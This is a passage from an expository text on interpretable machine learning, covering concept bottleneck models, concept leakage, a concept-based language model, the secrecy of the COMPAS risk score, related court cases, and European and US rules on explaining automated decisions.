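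When a neural network computes its own scores, training determines what each score represents, so somebody has to check that its label fits. This problem hardly arises for a point score such as CHADS2, where a doctor enters whether the patient has diabetes.

### Networks that name findings first

A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people have named, then computes its answer from those predictions alone. The idea predates deep learning's current popularity, but early versions were less accurate than ordinary networks. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived it in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) by resizing one layer of an ordinary network to have one unit per concept and training each unit to match its concept.

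They tried it on two tasks. One was to grade the severity of arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays on a four-level scale, using ten concepts that radiologists had scored, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The other used 11,788 photographs of the same 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The network needs the concept labels only during training.

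Koh and colleagues built bottleneck networks mainly so that people could interact with them. Their opening example is a radiologist who wants to ask whether the network found the joint too narrow, or to tell it that a bone spur is really there. Their objections to post-hoc methods differ from Rudin's. They argue that such methods fail when a network hasn't learned the concept, and that a person can't use them to edit a concept in isolation. They also tested whether bottleneck networks need less training data and cope better when the images change.

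The researchers trained the two halves of the network in three ways:

- **Independent.** They trained the concept half on the images and the answer half on the radiologists' or birdwatchers' labels, separately. In use, the answer half receives the predicted concepts.
- **Sequential.** They trained the concept half first, then trained the answer half on its predictions.
- **Joint.** They trained both halves at once to minimise the error in the answer plus λ times the total error in the concepts. They set λ to 1 for knees and 0.01 for birds.

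The table compares these with an ordinary network and with one that learned to predict the concepts as an extra task but didn't have to use them for its answer. For the ordinary network, the last column shows how well a linear classifier could recover the attributes from the network's internal numbers after training.

| Network | Typical error in knee grade | Birds misidentified | Bird attributes wrong |
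|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% |
| Ordinary network with concepts as an extra task | 0.425 | 16.2% | |

The bottleneck did not worsen the predictions on the knees. This is not very surprising, because radiologists use these same findings to decide the grade, so the concepts nearly determine the right answer. On the birds, the joint bottleneck made 2.4 more mistakes per hundred photographs than the ordinary network and 3.7 more than the network that learned from the same attribute labels without a bottleneck. The second comparison is fairer because both networks had the extra information in the labels.

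The half of the model that gives the answer is easier to read for birds than for knees. For birds, it is a logistic regression with 112 weights per species, which a patient reader could go through. For knees, it is a small neural network with three layers. A radiologist can see its ten inputs and find out what happens when she changes one, but she can't add up their contributions to get the answer.

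That kind of change, which Koh and colleagues call an intervention, is the design's main attraction. Suppose the network reports a bone spur, but the radiologist sees that it is an image artefact. She sets the spur's score to zero, and the answer half recalculates the grade. When Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing some of the network's wrong concept values with correct ones, accuracy rose well above that of the ordinary network. Outside a simulation, however, a radiologist sometimes changes a value that was right, and one who has to check ten findings on every X-ray has done most of the grading herself.

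Even so, this is a clear improvement over a heat map. Rudin's fourth premise is that people can't easily combine a black box with outside knowledge, but here they can enter a corrected finding directly into the calculation.

### Hidden information in the concept scores

A concept score can carry information beyond the concept it is named for, which researchers call concept leakage. Suppose a network gives one bird a 2% chance of having red wings and another bird 8%. A person reads both as "no red wings". But the joint and sequential versions of Koh's bird networks pass on the raw score from before its conversion into a probability, which here would be −3.9 for the first bird and −2.4 for the second. The half of the network that predicts the species can learn that a value near −2.4 is typical of a certain species for some reason unconnected with red wings.

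In 2021, Anita Mahinpei and colleagues showed that a network's concept scores can carry information beyond the concepts themselves. Their network scored images of handwritten digits on two concepts, whether the digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5. From those two scores alone, a classifier could tell odd digits from even ones better than chance, even among digits that were neither 4 nor 5. For those digits, the correct answer to both questions is always "no", which gives no information about whether the digit is odd or even. They also found that the obvious remedies didn't fully work.

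Koh's results fit this pattern. Joint training cut the bird errors from 24.3% to 19.9% but barely changed the accuracy of the attributes. Koh and colleagues explain that joint training lets the network refine its concepts to improve its answers, which could mean better concepts or hidden extra information. The independent bottleneck is the least likely to use hidden information, because the part that predicts the species was trained on the true attribute labels and could not learn a code from the decimals of the predicted ones. It misidentified 24.0% of the birds, against 17.5% for the ordinary network. Some of that gap comes from errors in the predicted attributes, but it is probably closer to the accuracy lost by making concepts keep their stated meanings.

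The bird labels are also a problem. The original attribute labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If most crows in the data have black wings, every crow in the training set is labelled as having black wings, even if its wings are out of view. The easiest way for a model to get such labels right is to recognise the species by any means and then list its usual attributes. It would then be inferring attributes from species, when the design suggests that it infers species from attributes.

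Andrei Margeloiu and colleagues looked for signs of this in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), using the same knee and bird data. They applied saliency methods to individual concept scores and concluded that the concepts didn't correspond to anything meaningful in the image. This evidence is weaker than the digit experiment because it relies on heat maps that have failed many tests, but it is still a reason for doubt. The researchers also had to use post-hoc methods to check a network that was supposed to need none.

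Leakage is a serious problem for the claim that these networks are faithful by construction. The causal part of the claim still holds, because the answer depends only on the concept scores. But if the score for "bone spur" also encodes which hospital took the X-ray, a radiologist who reads "bone spur: high, so severe arthritis" gets the wrong explanation. The effects of her corrections also become less predictable, because setting the score to zero removes the hospital information too. She can't detect any of this from the ten scores on her screen.

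### Repairs, and bottlenecks fitted afterwards

The most direct repair is to round each concept to yes or no, so that decimals can't carry hidden information. In 2022 Marton Havasi, Sonali Parbhoo and Finale Doshi-Velez proposed this, together with a side channel for information the concepts leave out. Rounding alone loses accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete. The side channel recovers some of that accuracy, but people can't read the information in it.

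Other researchers have tried to make each correction more useful. Findings tend to occur together, so correcting one usually gives information about others. The stochastic bottleneck models that Moritz Vandenhirtz and colleagues published in 2024 represent these correlations, so correcting one concept updates the rest. Nishad Singhi and colleagues proposed a separate module that does something similar. Radiologists also have little time to check concepts. *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes fitting a small set of decision trees to the half of the model that predicts the answer, and using them to pick the concepts most worth checking.

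In 2024, Chenming Shang and colleagues dealt with incomplete concept lists by adding unnamed units to the bottleneck and then searching for names that fit them. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) builds on both this line of work and the stochastic models, so researchers evidently don't regard either problem as solved.

Labelling concepts takes a lot of work. In 2023 Mert Yuksekgonul, Maggie Wang and James Zou introduced post-hoc concept bottleneck models, which avoid most of it. The method starts from a trained network and finds a direction in its internal numbers for each concept, using example images that show the concept or a text description of it. It then measures how far each new image lies along every direction and trains a simple weighted sum on those measurements. An optional extra part learns to correct the weighted sum's errors, which restores most of the lost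 accuracy but again bypasses the concepts.

Despite their name, these models are the kind of explanation Rudin rejects only if the original network still makes the decisions. If a hospital uses the new weighted sum to diagnose patients, the sum is the actual calculation. If the hospital keeps the original network and shows doctors the weighted sum as an explanation, the sum has all the problems of a stand-in model, including disagreement with the network on some patients.

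Fitting the bottleneck afterwards also assumes that the finished network learned the concepts, which seems risky given Koh's results. A linear classifier working from the ordinary bird network got 9.3% of the attributes wrong, nearly three times the error rate of a network trained to predict them.

### A language model with named concepts

Text has the same difficulty as images, and far more possible concepts. Early attempts covered narrow tasks. Chung-En Sun and colleagues, for example, used ChatGPT to list concepts for tasks such as sorting news stories into categories. A general language model needs a list that covers everything people write about.

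In August 2026 the company Guide Labs described such a model, Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The company's paper argues against post-hoc explanation more fully than Koh and colleagues did. Julius Adebayo, who led the random-weights tests of saliency maps, is a co-author. Guide Labs also wanted to control the model by turning concepts up or down, and to trace its output to similar passages in the training data.

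To build the list of concepts, Guide Labs first had a language model tag 44 million passages from 6.6 million documents, which produced about 500 million tags. The company grouped and merged these into more than 33,000 concepts, covering subjects from sports to tax law and styles from formal to sarcastic. A smaller program then labelled the whole training collection of more than a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

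Steerling processes text much as other language models do until the last step, where it has a list of numbers for each position, called the hidden state. An ordinary model converts this list directly into a score for every possible word. Steerling first splits it into three parts:

hidden state = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual

The named part is a weighted sum of learned directions, one for each of the 33,000 concepts. The unnamed part is also a weighted sum, with about three times as many unlabeled directions that the model found on its own. The residual is whatever remains. Because the next step only multiplies and adds, each word's score is exactly the sum of the three parts' contributions. In the later stages of training, Guide Labs limited the model to 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts per position to keep the list of reasons short.

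When the model is in use, the three parts always add up to the original hidden state, but only because the residual is defined as the hidden state minus the other two. Unlike in Koh's networks, information doesn't have to pass through the concepts. Training pushes the model to use them by sometimes deleting the residual at random and by penalising overlap between the unnamed and named concepts.

Guide Labs measured how much the concepts and the residual, which bypasses them, each contribute to a word's score, ignoring plus and minus signs. On average, 87.6% came from the concepts and 12.4% from the residual. The 87.6% includes an unstated share from concepts that nobody has named, so the part that a person could read in words is smaller than that.

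A small residual can still decide the outcome. In this invented example, the model has to choose between two words:

| | Named concepts | Unnamed concepts | Residual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word A | 4 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Word B | 4 | 3.5 | 0 | 7.5 |

The model picks word A, and 87.5% of A's score comes from concepts. Without the residual, it would have picked B. The named concepts, the only part a reader can interpret, contribute equally to both words' scores.

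Guide Labs had people rate how well the labels in its concept list matched typical words from the passages. The labels averaged 3.98 out of 5, against 3.50 for labels that other people had written. This shows that the list makes sense, but not that the model uses each concept as labelled. To test that, the company had another language model rate how well each concept's name matched the words that the concept makes more likely, and the average was 3.77 out of 5. Guide Labs acknowledges that leakage remains possible, and gives the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. The arithmetic would then be right, but the label would be incomplete.

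The model's structure alone did not make its concepts work well as controls. When Guide Labs added a concept's direction to the model late in its main training, about a third of the rarer concepts never switched on at any strength. The company had to train the model specifically to respond to these directions, and afterwards the steered text contained the requested concept more often and read better.

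### What Steerling gives up

Guide Labs reports that Steerling comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models built with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The table gives average scores in per cent for the base models and the versions trained further to follow instructions.

| Model | Base version, seven tests | Instruction version, six tests |
|---|---|---|
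| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Including Gemma 7B, which scored 60.4 as a base model, the six rivals average 57.8, and Steerling scores about 11% lower. Among the instruction versions, which are closer to what people use, the five rivals average 45.4 and Steerling scores 26% lower. All the rivals are also well behind the leading models of 2026. These comparisons can't separate the effect of readability from the effects of less computing power and different data.

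The company's scaling experiments come closer to doing so. Guide Labs trained two kinds of language model, each with and without the concept parts, across a thousandfold range of computing power. The concept versions had a small disadvantage that stayed roughly constant with scale. The concept parts made up about 89% of the parameters in a model of 10 million and 4% in Steerling, and Guide Labs expects them to make up less than 1% in the largest models. Its measures of readability also improved with scale, and the largest concept models used their concepts more accurately.

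This is the best evidence so far that the performance lost to readability needn't increase as language models grow, but it has weaknesses. The fitted curves imply that a concept model with unlimited resources would end up better than an ordinary one, which is hard to believe. Guide Labs thinks the smallest concept models did badly because the concept list was too big for them, which makes the later improvement look steeper. Steerling's error was also slightly higher than the curves predicted (2.72 against 2.61), and training directly optimises several of the readability measures. All the figures are the developer's own, so a test by an outside group, ideally against an ordinary model trained on the same data with the same computing power, would be stronger evidence than any of them.

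Guide Labs tried removing the residual so that every prediction would go through the concepts, but the model lost so much capability that the company kept the residual.

### Whether accuracy survives outside tables

Rudin's claim holds up less well for images and text than for credit files. The strongest plain networks in Chen's comparison beat their prototype versions by up to 3.5 percentage points, and the joint concept bottleneck trailed the ordinary bird network by 2.4 points. The 2.4-point gap means 24 extra mistakes per 1,000 photographs, compared with about six per 1,000 for the lender whose black box had an AUC 0.01 higher. Less readable designs, such as those with leaky scores, thousands of prototypes or a residual, also tend to lose less accuracy.

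The knee X-rays are the important exception, and much of medicine is similar. Where specialists already define a diagnosis by named findings, a network can predict those findings first with little loss of accuracy. In 2018 a team at DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London used this approach for eye disease. One network turned a retinal scan into a labelled map of the tissues, and another used the map to recommend how urgently the patient needed a specialist. The recommendations were as good as those of experts, and an eye doctor could check the map against the scan.

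Many other tasks, such as recognising a face or judging the tone of a letter, have no such list of findings. A developer must then either use an incomplete set of concepts or include a channel that nobody can read. Rudin has suggested that regulators bar a black box only where a readable model performs equally well. This rule would currently exclude few black boxes for such tasks.

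## Models that are opaque because they are secret

A secret point score becomes readable once its owner publishes it, but a neural network stays hard to read even when all its weights are public. Rudin uses "black box" for both kinds of model, but notes in an appendix that they cause different problems. People can at least see which variables a complicated public model uses and study its parts, whereas they may not even be able to run a proprietary one.

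In a 2016 article, Jenna Burrell of the University of California, Berkeley, distinguished three sources of opacity in machine learning. Two match Rudin's, and the third is that most people lack the training to read code or statistics.

| Why people can't follow the model | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| It is too complicated (Rudin and Burrell) | A neural network that reads X-rays | A simpler model, or explanation methods |
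| Its owner keeps it secret (Rudin and Burrell) | COMPAS | Disclosure |
| The reader lacks training (Burrell only) | A published regression formula given to a defendant | Teaching, or help from an expert |

Secrecy and complexity need different remedies. Publishing the millions of weights in an X-ray network wouldn't help a radiologist understand its predictions. Explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP have to run the model on altered cases, so outsiders can't use them on a secret model. The owner can, but then everyone else has to trust the owner's account.

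Publishing a formula doesn't change its predictions, so the most serious objection to Rudin, that readable models sometimes predict less accurately, is no reason to keep a simple formula secret. Alex John London's defence of black boxes is even a reason against secrecy, because it relies on careful testing, which is harder when only the owner can run the model.

### What outsiders know about COMPAS

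Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reports that the American justice system has used COMPAS to assess more than a million people since 1998. The core version has one model for violent crime and another for general crime. *Understanding risk with FOTRES* explains that both give a score from 1 to 10, which COMPAS labels low (1 to 4), medium (5 to 7) or high (8 to 10). The questionnaire asks, for example, whether the person's parents ever went to prison and how many of their friends take illegal drugs.

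The guide that the maker, Northpointe, writes for its users gives this formula for the violence score, before its conversion to the 1-to-10 scale:

violence score = −w × age − w × age at first arrest + w × history of violence + w × vocation and education + w × history of noncompliance

Each w is a weight that may differ from term to term, and the guide does not give the values. The last three terms are subscales, and Northpointe lists the questions in each one but does not say how it combines the answers. Experts designed the formula without any standard machine-learning algorithm. Rudin concludes from the documentation that COMPAS would be an interpretable model if Northpointe published it.

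Rudin and colleagues tested the published description against records from Broward County, Florida:

1. They looked for people with no earlier record, whose age at first arrest is their current age. If the formula is right, these people should have the lowest scores for their age.
2. They plotted everyone's score against age. If each year of age always counts the same, the lowest scores should lie on a straight line.
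3. The line was bent. The general score fell by about 0.056 for each year of age up to 33, by 0.032 a year up to 50, and by 0.021 a year after that.
4. They subtracted this age effect and tried to predict the rest of the score from criminal history, with and without race. Adding race reduced the typical error of their best model only from 0.520 to 0.506.

This is the basis for their claim that ProPublica's regression was wrong about race. But they did not have people's answers to the 12 questions on work and education or the 10 on drugs, and they fitted the general score's age curve to only 100 people. They call the result a conjecture.

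Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied for Northpointe in 2020. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, quote them as calling the formula a "clearly informal description" that leaves out how COMPAS transforms its variables. Rudin and her co-authors answer that the formula is an equation, and that any practitioner or reporter could misread it as they themselves did. Jackson and Mendoza also raised some fair technical objections. COMPAS counts arrests, whereas the Duke team had counted charges, and the violence score uses at most 26 of the 137 questions. The team found a somewhat clearer pattern when it switched to arrests.

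The exchange confirmed that secrecy was the main obstacle. Rudin and colleagues infer from Northpointe's reply that the score is an ordinary logistic regression on a few transformed inputs, and that the company was trying to patent the model in order to make it public.

### How accurate COMPAS is

Angelino and colleagues compared COMPAS with three-rule lists from CORELS, which use only age, sex and number of prior offences. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, compared COMPAS with people and with a formula that uses only age and number of prior convictions. They recruited 400 people online and gave each one short descriptions of 50 real defendants. Both studies used the Broward County records and counted how often each method correctly predicted a new arrest or crime within two years.

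| Method | Correct in Angelino and colleagues | Correct in Dressel and Farid |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 66.0% | 65% |
| Three-rule list | 66.5% | |
| Formula with age and prior convictions | | 67% |
| One layperson, on average | | 62% |
| Twenty laypeople, by majority vote | | 67% |

The difference between COMPAS and the rule list is much smaller than the variation between test samples, which was almost two percentage points. None of these methods is very accurate. About 45% of the defendants were arrested again within two years, so always predicting "no arrest" would be right about 55% of the time.

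Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, objects in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that Dressel and Farid probably tested their formula on the data they used to build it. They tested it on cases they had held back, but equivant is right that all the cases came from one county. The company also argues that the near-tie favors COMPAS because it shows that COMPAS reaches an AUC of about 0.70, a standard that is gaining acceptance for such tools. That may be so, but nearly matching a two-input formula gives a court no reason to buy a tool whose formula is secret.

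The result for laypeople has held up less well. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism*, repeated the experiment with nearly identical results, but found that algorithms beat people on three other data sets. This is a good argument for using a risk score, but it doesn't show that the score has to be secret.

Outsiders have trouble checking how well COMPAS works in their own area. According to a University of New Mexico study, *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, Jackson and Mendoza, the two researchers who defended COMPAS for its maker, did the jail's previous validation in 2020.

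### Typing errors and the Rodríguez case

How far Rudin's point about typing errors counts against COMPAS depends on how many entries matter. The table keeps her 1% error rate.

| What the clerk enters | Entries | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| The whole COMPAS form | 130 | 1 − 0.99^130 = 73% |
| Answers behind the violence score | 26 | 1 − 0.99^26 = 23% |
| Inputs to the three-rule list | 3 | 1 − 0.99^3 = 3% |

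The 73% chance of at least one error is correct for the whole form but too high for the risk score, since most of the questions concern a person's needs, such as drug treatment. Rudin and colleagues also exaggerate when they write that a 1% error rate could put several wrong entries on almost every questionnaire. With 130 entries, about 37% of forms would have two or more. The risk score has only six inputs by equivant's count, but some are subscales that combine many answers, and a clerk can mistype any of those answers.

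The team also found people in the Florida records whose scores looked too low. One man with a record of cocaine trafficking and a violent felony had a score of 1, the lowest possible. Under the published formula, such scores should be impossible unless someone entered the record wrongly or left part of it out. Only Northpointe can check whether this happened, and it could do so in minutes.

Glenn Rodríguez noticed the mistake on his form only after the parole board had refused him, which is understandable because the form was so long. Rudin and colleagues conclude from his case that access to the inputs isn't enough without the weights.

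The prison system could have corrected the answer, run the program again and given Rodríguez the new score without revealing the formula. Jackson and Mendoza say that every agency using COMPAS already has full access to its variables and logic, so a lack of procedure was probably as much to blame as secrecy. But a rerun would only have corrected the input. To argue that the question counted for too much, he would still have needed the weights.

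### What courts have ordered

In Wisconsin, Eric Loomis received six years in prison and five years of supervision. The judge considered three bar charts from COMPAS but later explained that he would have given the same sentence without them, so Chan (2024) overstates their role in writing that he based the sentence on them. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge a secret calculation. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his claim in State v. Loomis (2016), reasoning that he could check the answers behind his score and that the score was only one factor in the decision.

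COMPAS was opaque in Loomis because its maker kept the method secret, but the court did not order disclosure. It required reports containing COMPAS scores to carry warnings, including one that the maker has not revealed how it weighs the factors. These warnings do not let anyone check the scores. The law professor Brandon Garrett, whom Rudin and colleagues quote, points out that the judge who is supposed to use the score with discretion understands it no better than the defence does.

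In Houston the model was both secret and complicated. The school district used a program called EVAAS, from the software company SAS, to estimate from pupils' test results how much each teacher had taught them, and teachers could lose their jobs over low estimates. SAS kept the equations and code secret. Each score also depended on other teachers' data, so a teacher couldn't verify hers from her own pupils' results. In 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers to take their due-process claim to trial. He wrote that if secrecy made a fair procedure impossible, the remedy was to end the policy and keep the trade secrets protected. The district settled that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers because of scores they couldn't verify.

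An Idaho case shows how disclosure can expose a flawed formula. The state had cut the home-care budgets of people with developmental disabilities and refused to reveal its formula, claiming it was a trade secret. A federal court ordered disclosure, and the formula turned out to be a spreadsheet. Experts for the recipients then showed that the state had built it on unreliable data. In 2016 the judge ruled that the formula violated due process and ordered the state to fix it.

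In 2016, Arkansas began using software to set the number of hours of home care that disabled people received, and many lost hours without an explanation they could use. Lawyers for the recipients found that the software had handled some conditions wrongly, including diabetes and cerebral palsy. In 2018, a state judge ruled that Arkansas had adopted the method without proper public notice and barred the state from using it until it followed the required procedure.

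Later rulings have been mixed. In 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the law behind SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government records to find possible welfare fraud. The government had kept the risk model secret, so the judges couldn't establish whether it was simple or complex. They held that the law protected people's privacy too little, partly because nobody could verify the system. In the United States, courts have disagreed about TrueAllele, a secret and complicated program that matches mixed DNA samples to suspects. In 2021 a New Jersey appeals court ordered the maker to let a defendant's experts examine the source code under a confidentiality order. The following year, New York's highest court ruled that another defendant had no right to the source code.

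COMPAS itself came before a federal court in New York again when people imprisoned for crimes they committed as minors sued the parole board. In 2021 the court ordered Northpointe to show data and statistical models behind the scores to the plaintiffs' expert, also under a confidentiality order. Such an order lets one expert check a model for one lawsuit, but it doesn't help the next prisoner who finds a mistake in his form.

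### Intellectual property

Companies defend secrecy mainly by arguing that nobody would invest in a model that competitors could copy for free. Rudin and colleagues accept that this is reasonable for a company that spent years developing COMPAS. But they argue that criminal justice does not need this incentive, because interpretable machine learning models predict equally well and academics will build them at no cost to the courts. Rudin also suggests paying developers a lump sum and then releasing the model.

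There is evidence that this can work. New Jersey's courts use the Public Safety Assessment, a nine-factor risk score funded by a charitable foundation, and anyone can look up how it assigns points. But Northpointe sells more than a formula. A court also needs software, training and regular checks of the score against local data. Academics seldom keep providing these for decades. A company could sell those services with a public formula, although it would probably earn less.

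A patent would protect the investment without secrecy. Moore (2017), in *Trade Secrets and Algorithms as Barriers to Social Justice*, explains that inventors must describe their inventions in detail to get a patent, and that copyright law permits fair use. Trade secret law has few such limits and requires no application. If Northpointe patented its model as planned, defendants could therefore read the formula, but rivals could not sell it. However, patents on calculations done by computer have been hard to get in the United States since a 2014 Supreme Court decision.

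Rudin's strongest point is that companies don't bear the consequences of their models' mistakes. A prisoner may serve extra years because of a wrong entry, while the company that sold the score loses nothing. Her example of the danger is BreezoMeter, whose proprietary air-quality model Google used during the California wildfires of August 2018. The model rated the air ideal for outdoor activities when several other models rated it dangerous and people were finding ash on their cars. Rudin writes that the public will never find out why it was so wrong, and that the government's free air-quality index would have been reliable.

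The BreezoMeter example supports a narrower claim than the one about COMPAS. People noticed BreezoMeter's error within days without seeing the formula, because they could look outside and compare other readings, so secrecy hid only the cause. If a parole score is too high, the prisoner stays in prison and nobody learns whether he would have reoffended, so outsiders need the formula much more. Rudin also concedes that BreezoMeter might not have developed its technology if it had been forced to reveal the model.

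### Gaming and the reward for complication

Rudin argues that a model open to gaming was probably badly designed, in response to people who defend secrecy as a way to prevent manipulation. If a credit score measures creditworthiness, people who try to raise their scores will pay their bills on time and owe less, which is what lenders want.

That answer works when the inputs cause the outcome or can't change. Nobody can fake their age, and a person can keep the number of prior offences low only by avoiding arrest, so the three-rule list is almost impossible to game. It works less well when people report the inputs themselves. COMPAS asks how hard it is for the person to find a job that pays more than the minimum wage, and a defendant can guess which response looks better whether or not the formula is public. The argument that secrecy prevents gaming is strongest for fraud detection, where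 a cheat who knows which transactions attract attention can avoid them. The Dutch government used this argument to defend SyRI, but the court ruled against the government.

Secrecy also gives companies a reason to make their models complicated, because, as Rudin points out, a simple proprietary model is easy to reverse-engineer. Suppose a company sells a point score based on five yes-or-no findings. A competitor could work out the five point values and the constant from just six scores, one for a person with none of the findings and five for people who each have a different one of the findings. A score that adds up 137 such findings would take 138 carefully chosen cases, and one that uses curves and combinations would take far more.

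A company that charges for each prediction can lose money by finding a short formula that works as well as a long one, because the short one is easier to copy. This is an argument about incentives, and no one, including Rudin, has shown that Northpointe lengthened its questionnaire to deter copying. Most of the 137 questions are used to assess needs. The violence score uses at most 26 of them and is simple enough that Rudin's team could work out part of it from public records.

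## What rules require: an explanation or a readable model

Rudin proposes two rules that would cover complicated models as well as secret ones. The first would ban deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions "when there exists an interpretable model with the same level of performance". The second, which she calls weaker, would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem.

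### Who would have to prove what

The first proposal depends on whether a transparent model exists for the task. A critic can prove that one does by producing it, but a company can't prove that none exists. Even a proof of optimality from CORELS or GOSDT covers only rule lists or decision trees built from the inputs supplied. Rudin wants organisations to be responsible for using black boxes only when no transparent model exists, and she suggests treating the sale of an unnecessary black box as a form of false advertising. Nobody could meet that burden if courts took it literally. Under a workable version, a documented search by a competent team would be enough, or outsiders could challenge the company with a model of their own.

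Outsiders need data to build a readable model that matches a black box. Rudin's group could match COMPAS because the Florida records were public, but a bank's loan files are not. A rule requiring readable models would also need a transition period, since somebody might publish a readable model in 2028 that matches a black box a hospital bought in 2026.

Judging whether two models have "the same level of performance" requires a measure, a set of test cases and a margin within which results count as equal. If the earlier lender tests its black box (true AUC 0.81) and its readable model (true AUC 0.80) on 1,000 past applicants, and the two measured AUCs have a correlation of 0.9, the measured gap has a 95% margin of error of about 0.017. Because that is larger than the true gap of 0.01, the lender probably can't show that its black box is better. A critic can't show that the models are equal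 either, so the side with the burden of proof would probably lose.

With 100,000 applicants, the margin of error shrinks to about 0.0017, and even a true gap of 0.002 would often count as a real difference. A rule without a stated tolerance would therefore exempt many large lenders but apply to small ones. Lawmakers would have to choose a tolerance, such as 0.005, and so decide how many extra errors to accept in exchange for a readable model.

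The second proposal avoids most of this, because the company publishes both figures and readers can judge the gap themselves. But the company decides how hard to work on the readable model. It could fit an untuned logistic regression, report a large gap and keep its black box. Rudin expects the fear of criticism to encourage care, but critics can rerun the test only if they have the data. An independent tester with access to the company's records would be a stronger safeguard. A company bound only by the first proposal would also have a reason not to look for a readable model. The duty to report would remove that reason.

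Rudin warns that the first proposal, if applied too broadly, could make companies less involved in areas where machine learning might benefit society. She expects it to rule out the sale of recidivism models and possibly credit scores, but she doesn't list the decisions it should cover.

### The right to an explanation in Europe

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. It allows exceptions when a contract requires such a decision, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in these decisions. In 2019 Rudin complained that it was unclear whether that information had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model.

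The Court of Justice of the European Union settled part of the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic facts equal weight, but the score it sent her contradicted the refusal by showing very good credit standing.

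A Viennese court appointed an expert to work out what information the company had to give her. He listed the data it had used, the formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. He also wanted the company to hand over a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its explanation.

The Court of Justice did not adopt this list, but held that she had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, and a system's complexity doesn't excuse its owner from explaining it. The national court could accept a counterfactual explanation, which states how far different data would have changed the result.

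The words "actually applied" rule out an explanation that gives weight to an input the model ignores. The person must also be able to understand which of her data the company used, so a lender that mentioned only her debt when its model also used her race would probably break the rule. But she can't check the explanation herself. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much she may see. Austria could not keep a rule that normally denied access when a trade secret was at stake. An unfaithful explanation is unlawful, but it could easily go unnoticed unless she complains and an official examines the model.

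The ruling makes readable models easier to defend, though it doesn't favour them. A lender with a six-line point score could send the customer her points and a sentence about each. Publishing a formula with 137 inputs would not satisfy the Court, even if the formula used only addition. The right also applies only to decisions made by machine alone. In 2023 the Court held that a credit score can be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it, but a doctor who weighs a score among other evidence is probably outside the rule.

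### The AI Act and its new dates

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, goes further. Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. Article 86 gives people seriously affected by a decision the right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers uses such as credit assessment and hiring, even when a person had the final say, but it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

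Neither article sets a test for whether an explanation is faithful to the model, and neither gives preference to readable models. A developer could offer a saliency map under Article 13 and argue that it helps doctors interpret the output. An explanation that names the wrong factors should fail Article 86 because it misstates the main elements of the decision, but the person who receives it is no better able to detect the error than under the GDPR.

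The European Union's duties for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them days beforehand. A summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring, and 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products. The law's recitals attribute the delay to late technical standards, slow preparation by national authorities and a heavier compliance burden than lawmakers had expected.

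The amendments don't change the wording of Article 13. But their operative text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets the European Commission limit how Articles 9 to 15 apply to systems in some regulated products if product law already protects people equally well. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify which, so Article 13 may never apply in full to some medical devices.

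It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the delay covers most of the high-risk duties in Chapter III, and Article 86 is in another chapter. The right to an explanation may therefore have started in August 2026. A lender could argue that the right depends on the high-risk category, whose rules don't apply until December 2027. Until a court or the Commission settles this, a refused borrower is safer relying on the GDPR.

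### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must state the specific principal reasons, and saying that the applicant did not reach the passing score is not enough. The official commentary requires the reasons to describe factors that the lender actually scored. A lender therefore cannot cite an input that the model never uses, even if conditional SHAP attributes part of the score to it.

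The commentary also suggests two ways to choose the reasons from a point score. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people who barely passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who barely passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
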